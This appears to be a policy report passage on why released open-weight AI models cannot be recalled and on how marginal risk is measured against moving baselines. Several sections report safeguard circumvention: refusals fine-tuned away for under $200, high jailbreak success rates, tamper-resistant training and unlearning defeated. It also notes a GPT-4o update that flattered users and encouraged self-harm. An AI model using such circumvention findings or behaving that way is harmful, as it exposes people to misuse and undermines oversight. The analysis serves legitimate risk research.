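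Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill tried to get around this by comparing Australian states in a 2010 study. Gun suicides fell most where the government had bought back the most guns per person, and they estimated that the buyback cut the gun suicide rate by almost 80 percent. They found no sign that people had switched to other methods. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar but much less precise. An 80 percent cut from removing a fifth of the guns is hard to believe unless those guns were unusually dangerous or many households gave up their only one. With so few states to compare, the true effect could be much smaller.

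Other researchers found no clear effect. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi found little evidence of a break around 1996 in the long-run trends in gun homicides or suicides. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran concluded that the laws had not reduced gun homicide, and later pointed out that New Zealand also went for years without a mass shooting although it had not banned the same guns. New Zealand's run ended in 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch with semiautomatic weapons. Several of the researchers were not neutral, as Chapman had campaigned for gun control and Baker and McPhedran had ties to shooting organizations.

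The reform's effect on homicide is especially hard to measure because Australia had fewer than 100 gun homicides in most years even before the reform. A test for a sudden break could also easily miss an effect that built up over several years. The evidence is better for suicide than for homicide, but it is not very strong for either.

Even a clear effect could not be credited to the buyback alone, because the same agreement brought in registration of all guns, stricter licensing, a waiting period and storage rules. Those rules covered the many guns that people bought later. Australians now own more than four million guns, more than before Port Arthur, though few are of the types banned in 1996. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney with guns that one of them owned legally, and the federal government announced another national buyback.

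## AI models already released and why they cannot be recalled

AI models cannot be recalled through a buyback, as guns can. An owner who hands in a gun no longer has it, but someone who handed in a model could keep a perfect copy, and the authorities would have no way of knowing.

### What is in circulation

As of early December 2026, the most capable open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in early November. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had been the most capable since July. Other strong open-weight models include Z.ai's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December and is the most capable American one.

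The best openly released models are improving quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. In its May 2026 figures, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores 142, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. More models will probably follow, at least from China. Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open-source development in the week Moonshot announced K3, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects.

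Download counts give only a rough idea of how many people use these models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face and had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. Automated systems often download the same model many times, so the number of users is far smaller.

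Many users of open-weight models never download them, because other companies run the models on their own servers and sell access. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that publishing the weights lets other organizations serve the customers that Moonshot can't. These hosting companies can monitor users and close accounts, but a customer who loses one account can try another host or rent a server and run the model privately.

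People also publish altered versions of released models. Most are harmless, such as compressed copies for small computers or versions trained for a particular language. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Little is known about how much people use the altered text models, because nobody monitors a model on a private machine.

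Removing a model's built-in refusals is cheap. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had done it to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, with little loss of general ability. Some users don't need to alter the model at all. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests at Anthropic. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in that result. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already found gaps in the previous version's safeguards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

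### How the stock differs from cars, devices and guns

| | Cars | Connected devices | Guns | Downloaded AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more unit | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens or hundreds of dollars | Hundreds of dollars | Almost nothing |
| Working life | Often 20 years or more | About a decade | Generations | No limit |
| Repair by the maker | Recalls, which many owners ignore | Updates, until support ends | Occasional recalls for defects | None |
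| What removes old units | Wear and crashes | Breakdown and replacement | Loss, seizure and buybacks | Deletion of every copy |
| Usefulness over time | Falls | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Stays the same, or rises with better tools and more training |

Released AI models are harder to recall than old cars, mainly because making another copy costs almost nothing. Scrapping nine tenths of the old cars on the road would prevent a lot of crashes. By contrast, if 10,000 people had copies of an AI model and 9,999 of them deleted theirs, the remaining person could put it back on the internet the same day. A compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes about three hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

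Turnover therefore has no real equivalent for released AI models. Users often switch to newer models, but the old files remain available, so people who want a flawed version can keep using it even after the developer publishes a corrected one.

Hosted models are much easier to withdraw. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have taken back. Governments can also force the withdrawal of hosted models, but none could now withdraw Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026)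 reports that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's hosted Fable and Mythos models a month before the K3 launch.

### What taking a model down achieves

A developer or hosting site can still delete its own copy of a model, which deters casual users and breaks software that downloads the model automatically.

When a developer takes down a model, people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, after realizing that the team had skipped the required test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the model and soon posted it again. In August 2024, Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model. Users uploaded the same weights to a new page on the site.

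Hosting sites did not try hard to suppress either model, so these cases don't show how well a determined effort would work. If the major sites agreed to block a model and its altered versions, most people would have trouble finding it. But file-sharing networks have no central operator who could block it, and anyone who had already saved the file would still have it. Removal works best before many people have copied a model, and copying starts within minutes of a popular release.

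### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Open-weight models already released limit the value of a safeguard on a new hosted model only to the extent that they can do the same things. The usual measure is the lag between a hosted model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Epoch AI has twice used its general index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gives a separate estimate for cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

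| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability since January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
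| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of "matching". Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the hosted model is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would increase the lag in the May 2026 estimate from four months to six.

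The measured lag between open-weight and hosted models also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, the model matched a hosted one released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model has come out since, so the lag has grown by a day every day. If each new open-weight leader is two months behind at release and holds the lead for four months, the lag rises from two months to six before the next release, and averages four. The lag reported in a headline about a new release will therefore nearly always be smaller than the long-run average.

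An index with many easy tests will make GLM-5.2 and the hosted GPT-5.5 look similar. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of high-school mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can also tune their models to do well on public tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than hosted ones on private tests, so it thinks its own estimates may be too low.

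The true lag may also be longer because companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves for months. This affects how much warning society gets, but it matters less to a person choosing between available models.

It isn't clear that open-weight models lag further behind in cyber capability than in general capability. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they do, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Big jumps in capability complicate the comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had measured, and in July the agency did not know how soon open-weight models would match them. It later found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude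 Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) concludes that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

All these estimates put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind. The exact gap depends on the capability and the date.

### Why a matching score is not enough

An open-weight model can match a hosted one on a test and still be a poor substitute in practice. The open-weight K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But it ranked only 13th on a leaderboard of performance in real users' sessions, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The ranking is based on signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands in more than 17,500 sessions. The two results don't conflict, because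 they cover different kinds of work, but a buyer who looked only at Terminal-Bench would expect too much.

Open-weight models often do worse on long tasks than on short ones. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its overall result was closer to that of Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

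Other differences make the open-weight model more useful to a criminal. CAISI measured the hosted models' capabilities with their developers' external filters switched off. The public versions have those filters, so they may help an attacker less than their scores suggest. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after a few more tries.

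Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model is unable to do one of the steps.

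### How old models age

An old AI model keeps its abilities even as newer models overtake it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on Epoch AI's index, nine points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, in August 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159, and the gap had doubled to 18 points. But gpt-oss-120b remains far ahead of the original GPT-4, which scores 126 and led the field in 2023.

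People can make an old model more capable without changing its weights. They can connect it to a search engine, let it run and test its own code, or have several copies check each other's work. In a 2023 paper, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements, along with forms of extra training. Most of those they examined raised test scores at least as much as using five times the computing power in the original training would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

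Further training can considerably improve an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after the initial stage, covering hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, the score rose from 56 to 61 percent. Few organizations could afford this much training for a model of that size, but others can copy the improved model once a developer publishes it.

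A safety test on the day of release can underestimate what people will eventually do with a model. Testers can allow for this by giving the model good tools and fine-tuning it themselves, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, but they can't test it with tools nobody has invented yet.

An old model does become less dangerous in some ways. Its knowledge goes out of date unless someone adds a search tool, software companies fix flaws it could have exploited, and banks learn to recognize the scams it writes. But defenders have to keep up, and all this does little about information that stays true, such as how to make a poison.

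### Who can run the largest models

Anyone with a large enough drive can store Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people can run it at home. Like K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, which take 5.6 terabytes in the standard format. To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory of graphics chips, and the largest consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes. Even the compressed 1.4-terabyte version would need 44 of these cards.

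A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-center chips has about 2.3 terabytes of such memory. It costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but cloud companies rent similar machines by the hour. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and tested the model on cloud servers like these. A criminal group with some money and technical skill could do the same, though it would have to get past any checks the cloud company makes on its customers.

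Someone with only a gaming computer has to use a smaller model. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes when compressed and fits on a single good graphics card. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of such a model, scores 145 in Epoch AI's figures. That is slightly above Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's largest model nine months earlier. The difference is too small to call either model better, and a compressed copy on a home computer might do a little worse than the hosted version.

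Hardware lengthens the lag for people who can't or won't rent a server, but doesn't make it permanent. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any size within a year. A teenager at home may be about a year behind, while an organized group with rented servers is a few months behind. The teenager can also pay a company to run the larger model, but the company can see what he asks.

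### Safeguards meant to travel with the weights

Because users can switch off outside filters and remove ordinary refusals, researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to separate from the model. The main approaches are to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, erase it afterwards, or make the finished model harder to retrain.

Developers filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Before training, software usually checks the documents quickly for suspicious terms, examines the flagged ones more closely, and discards those on the dangerous subject. In a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The resulting models contained little knowledge of the subject,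 and it was still hard to add after an attack that trained them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text.

The filter also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the question, so connecting one to a search engine or a collection of papers would restore part of what the filter had removed.

Results from filtering training data have varied between models and subjects. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Within science, filtering seems to work better for whole fields than for narrow topics. It may be a poor fit for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model might also infer some of the missing facts from harmless text. Developers may not discover that a filter has failed until training ends, and correcting it can mean retraining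 the model from scratch.

Developers can try to erase knowledge of a dangerous subject from a finished model without fully retraining it, which researchers call unlearning. They train the model further to give useless answers about that subject while keeping its other abilities. Often this only hides the knowledge. When Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods in 2024, they recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

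Tamper-resistant training repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model to remove a safeguard, then adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat it. Developers have to prepare for every attack before they release the model, because anyone who downloads it can keep trying new ones in private indefinitely.

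Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them expensive. A safeguard that took $100,000 and a team of specialists to remove would stop many people who could now do it for $200. But if even one group removed it, they could publish the modified model for others to use.

These methods can change future models but not those already released. If four developers filter their training data and a fifth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, people who want the missing knowledge will download the unfiltered one. Filtering is most useful for capabilities that no open-weight model has yet. If a capability is already available, filtering next year's model would at least keep it from surpassing this year's best unfiltered model in that capability, until someone else publishes a better one.

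## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Measuring marginal risk requires choosing a baseline, and that choice can determine the result before testing begins. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model that can do exactly what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do. The new model would give a criminal much more help than the technology of 2023, but no more than the models he can already download from Hugging Face.

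### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for estimating how much risk open-weight models add to what closed models and older technology already allow. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
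2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. List the existing defenses, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defenses.
5. Judge how easily new defenses could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Without the second step, it is easy to blame a model for harm that people could have done anyway. In 2023, researchers showed that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same information was already on public websites.

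An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have AI with people who don't. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, describes one on biological weapons. People with only internet access found relevant information about as often as people who also had a chatbot. The chatbots dated from 2023, so we can't apply the result to current models. But without the internet-only group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with everything its users found.

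Few researchers had made such comparisons carefully. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of those six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

One threat they analyzed themselves was sexual deepfakes. Individuals, and groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, make most of these, and they target people they know as well as celebrities. The existing risk was substantial. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot running older software had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Existing defenses did little to stop people from making the images, because the software ran on ordinary computers. They worked somewhat better against distribution,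 since social media companies could remove images and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinated takedowns.

Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerable risk. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill could use it. New defenses looked difficult because many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and nobody could realistically stop them from spreading. Websites could still remove models tailored to making such images. Among the uncertainties, the team noted that even if future models had robust safeguards, people would keep misusing those already released.

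The team reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches for security flaws. In February 2024 they judged the added risk low, partly because they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models for this. That judgment has held up poorly, since GLM 5.3 can now do the closely related job of turning published fixes into working attacks. Any estimate of marginal risk should therefore state when it was made.

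Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also lacks a way to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The conclusion about deepfakes came from comparing open image models as a group with Photoshop and other older tools. If a developer published one more image model today, an assessor could compare it with the image models already on people's laptops and conclude that it adds almost no risk. Both comparisons would follow the six steps correctly.

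### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025) named these two kinds of comparison in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

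A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose that hackers would break into 1,000 small companies a year with 2023 technology, that the best models in circulation have raised that number to 1,400, and that a new open-weight model would raise it to 1,430. The new model adds 430 break-ins, or 43 percent, relative to the pre-AI baseline, but 30, or about 2 percent, relative to the post-AI baseline. A developer that refuses to release any model that increases break-ins by more than 10 percent would withhold this one under the pre-AI baseline and publish it under the post-AI baseline.

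Both numbers are correct. The developer could prevent 30 break-ins by withholding the model, provided nobody else releases an equivalent, so 30 is the relevant figure for its decision. A government deciding how much to spend on defenses, or whether to restrict such models in general, needs the figure of 430.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other baselines in use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The last two change whenever the company or its competitor releases a new model.

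### Ten releases that each add 10 percent

If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the risk starts at 100 units and developers publish ten models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last and each raising the current risk by 10 percent. One assessor approves any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the current risk. Another approves any release that leaves the risk no more than 50 percent above the starting level.

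| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over current stock (limit 10%) | Increase over the start (limit 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10%, passes | 10%, passes |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 10%, passes | 21%, passes |
| 3 | 121 | 133 | 10%, passes | 33%, passes |
| 4 | 133 | 146 | 10%, passes | 46%, passes |
| 5 | 146 | 161 | 10%, passes | 61%, fails |
| 10 | 236 | 259 | 10%, passes | 159%, fails |

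The assessor with the moving baseline approves all ten releases, and risk ends at about 2.6 times its starting level. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating. It concludes that companies or regulators must decide how much risk is tolerable before they measure increases.

Each release also adds more than the one before. The first adds 10 units and the tenth adds nearly 24, because each adds 10 percent of a larger total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

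Measurement errors compound as well. If every assessor finds a 10 percent increase when the true increase is 12 percent, risk ends at 311 units instead of 259. Overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out, but Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

The example is too pessimistic in other ways. Many new models add little to the risk from existing ones, and defenses improve over time. If better defenses cut the risk by 5 percent after each release, the risk would end at 155 units, and cuts of about 9 percent would keep it constant. The 2025 report likewise suggests that stronger defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

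### How earlier releases excuse later ones

A post-AI baseline is somewhat circular. The fifth release looks acceptable because risk already stands at 146 units, but 46 of those units come from four earlier releases that were judged acceptable by the same argument. The baseline is also hard to lower because nobody can recall open-weight models.

Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own earlier models. If one company made all ten releases and had to exclude its own models, the baseline would stay at 100, and its second release, at 121, would fail the 10 percent test. But if two companies took turns, each could cite the other's latest model, and all ten releases would pass.

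The problem is worse if a baseline includes models that competitors are expected to release. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In the example, a developer that counted the next nine releases in its baseline could publish the tenth model immediately, raising the risk from 100 to 259 in one step while reporting an increase of 10 percent.

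Courts have heard similar excuses. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a deadly cancer. Each mining company can truthfully argue that he would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. By that measure, no company caused any harm, although asbestos made him ill. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable.

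### Krueger's case against marginal risk

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to marginal risk as a basis for policy because he thinks it makes unreasonable risks look reasonable. He imagines a biology lab so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Another lab being equally careless would not make the first lab's conduct acceptable.

That is clearly right, but a correct calculation of marginal risk would also rule out the second lab. Together the two labs have a 1.99 percent chance per month of starting a pandemic, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The excuse works only when one source of danger can substitute for another, as when a criminal needs just one model without safeguards. Krueger's comparison therefore fits accidents, such as a developer losing control of an AI system, better than it fits misuse.

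Williams and colleagues point out that biologists occasionally reason this way. If several labs already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more lab fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would bring new risks. But those labs operate under much stricter oversight than AI developers do.

Krueger's other objections are harder to answer. A developer can lower the marginal risk of each release without slowing down by making smaller releases more often. Twenty releases that each add 4.9 percent would bring the risk to the same 259 units as the ten in the example, and each would pass even a 5 percent test. The number of companies also matters. If ten companies each add 1 percent a month, total risk grows by about 10 percent a month, though each company can call its own contribution tiny.

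He also doubts that one developer's share of a catastrophic risk is small enough to ignore. He counts between three and ten leading developers, so dividing the risk equally gives each between a third and a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

Krueger accepts that this division is too simple when the danger is very high, because the disaster would probably happen with or without any one company. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The third raises the total risk from about 2 to about 3 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, the third raises the total by only 3.2 percentage points, from 96 to 99.2 percent. So a developer's marginal risk can look small because the whole industry is extremely reckless.

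His most basic complaint is that the concept treats other companies' behavior as fixed. Each developer calculates what it adds to a dangerous situation, and nobody works on an agreement to make it less dangerous. A single company can fairly reply that it doesn't control its competitors. That reply is much weaker from a government, which can regulate all the companies in its territory and negotiate with other governments about the rest.

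### The case for comparing anyway

Defenders of marginal risk reply that a safeguard has drawbacks even when it prevents nothing. In the break-in example, a perfect safeguard on the new model would prevent only the 30 extra break-ins, and none if the new model were no better than existing ones. The 2025 report similarly argues that attention to marginal risk keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger.

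This argument depends on the safeguard having no effect on total harm. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is often the case. Bad medical advice, for instance, does more damage as more people use models that give it, whatever other models are available.

A strict standard can also backfire if only careful companies follow it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, discussed this problem in a June 2025 report. A baseline fixed at 2023 gives consistent results, but it could hold back the developers that respect it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and customers might then switch to those companies' models. The Forum also acknowledged the danger of a moving baseline, which it calls "risk creep", and described the choice of baseline as an open question.

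The other common defense is that absolute risk is very hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues note that there are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on models and expert opinion. They add that the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments know more about the people who might misuse them.

*MARIA* (2025) presents a method for organizations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. It recommends measuring the difference between the two because the true outcomes are often unknown or too expensive to establish. This makes sense for an insurer that replaces its old way of sorting claims, because the old process stops. But a new public AI model is added to those already in use, so total risk can grow even if no model is riskier than the last.

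Risk is hard to measure, which is a reason to compare it with a baseline, but not a reason to prefer a post-AI baseline to one from 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to make the earlier comparison. Researchers first estimate how likely each step of an attack would be without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert reviewers, and then estimate how much the models change those figures. The results may be far off, but estimating risk against a post-AI baseline isn't easy either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that the effect of any release on later harm is complex to estimate and depends on context.

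### Remedies for a moving baseline

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem, and adds that companies' differing baselines can create a false sense of safety. The table shows the results of applying several possible rules to the ten releases. Its last column assumes that developers reduce the risk of each release just enough to pass.

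| Rule | First release to fail | Final risk if developers adjust each release to pass |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% over current stock | None | 259 |
| The same, but developers report both baselines | None | 259 |
| At most 10 units per release | Second | 200 |
| At most 50% over the starting level | Fifth | 150 |
| Equal shares of that 50% for ten expected releases | First | 150 |
| No increase over current stock | First | 100 |

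Reporting both baselines would require the fifth developer to print "61 percent above the starting level" next to "10 percent above existing models", but it would not block any release. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least say which baseline they use and be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates. Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt because nobody has to agree on a risk limit first, but it helps only if someone reads the figures and acts on them. Alaga and Chen also want developers to prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

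Fixing the reference date stops the baseline from moving, but the date gets harder to use over time. Search engines now show AI-written answers above the links, so assessors can't easily give a control group only the tools of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum points out that risk also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If other causes added 2 percent between releases and the assessor wrongly attributed the increase to AI, the fourth release would fail instead of the fifth.

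Comparing risk with its level on a fixed date can also miss an increase spread across many models. Suppose the starting level was 100 units, and each of ten models helped with a different crime and added 10 units. An assessor who compared each model separately with the starting level would find an increase of 10 percent, well under the 50 percent limit, even though the total had doubled to 200. To catch this, assessors would need a limit on the combined risk of all the models. Regulators of American rocket launches set a small precedent when they replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic releases and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

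Some proposals let the baseline move but set stricter conditions. For example, European transport regulators have long used a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This baseline can only move toward greater safety, because the rule allows no increase in risk. Applied to AI, the rule would block any model that made misuse even slightly easier, however useful the model was, and few governments or companies would accept that.

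The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to match the strictness of the industry's current safety standards and share information about their safeguards. These promises would prevent a race to weaken safeguards. But if the added risk in the ten-release example came from better capabilities, they would not reduce it, and the total would still reach 259.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reserves the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. If closed models improved as fast as the ten releases, all ten might be released without those checks.

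Forecasts of future releases are useful if the expected releases are counted toward the limit on total risk instead of the baseline. If an authority expects ten releases and wants to keep the overall increase to 50 percent, each release can raise the current risk by about 4.1 percent. But if twenty models arrive and each uses its full share, risk rises from 100 units to 225 instead of 150. The authority would have to revise the shares as models were released, and developers would presumably dispute every revision.

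A cumulative cap limits total risk most directly, but someone has to divide the allowance among developers. If developers use it in order of release, the fifth release can add only 3.6 of the 14.6 units it would otherwise have added. Its developer must remove three quarters of the added risk, although the first four developers did not have to remove any. This order rewards companies for rushing, and later releases could add no risk unless better defenses lowered the total.

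A cap also binds only the developers a regulator can reach. If a company elsewhere published the fifth model unchanged, risk would rise to 161 units, and no one could recall the model. Defenders would have to cut the total by about 7 percent to get back to the cap, and until they did, the regulator could approve only models that added no risk.

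## How AI developers and governments count models already in circulation

Several AI developers' policies let them require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without strong ones. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and what protections they require. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of the thirteen took competitors' models into account. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

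### OpenAI's conditions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and it also requires them during development for a Critical model.

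OpenAI allows an exception if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Such a release, it argues, could make severe harm more likely and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that capability if it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
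- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival model is open-weight, since almost any working filter on a hosted OpenAI model would be more protective than the rival's safeguards. The main remaining limit would be the overall level of risk, which OpenAI judges for itself.

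Other developers' models also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The four conditions don't apply to that judgment, so a rival's weak safeguards could make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements. The company does, however, promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

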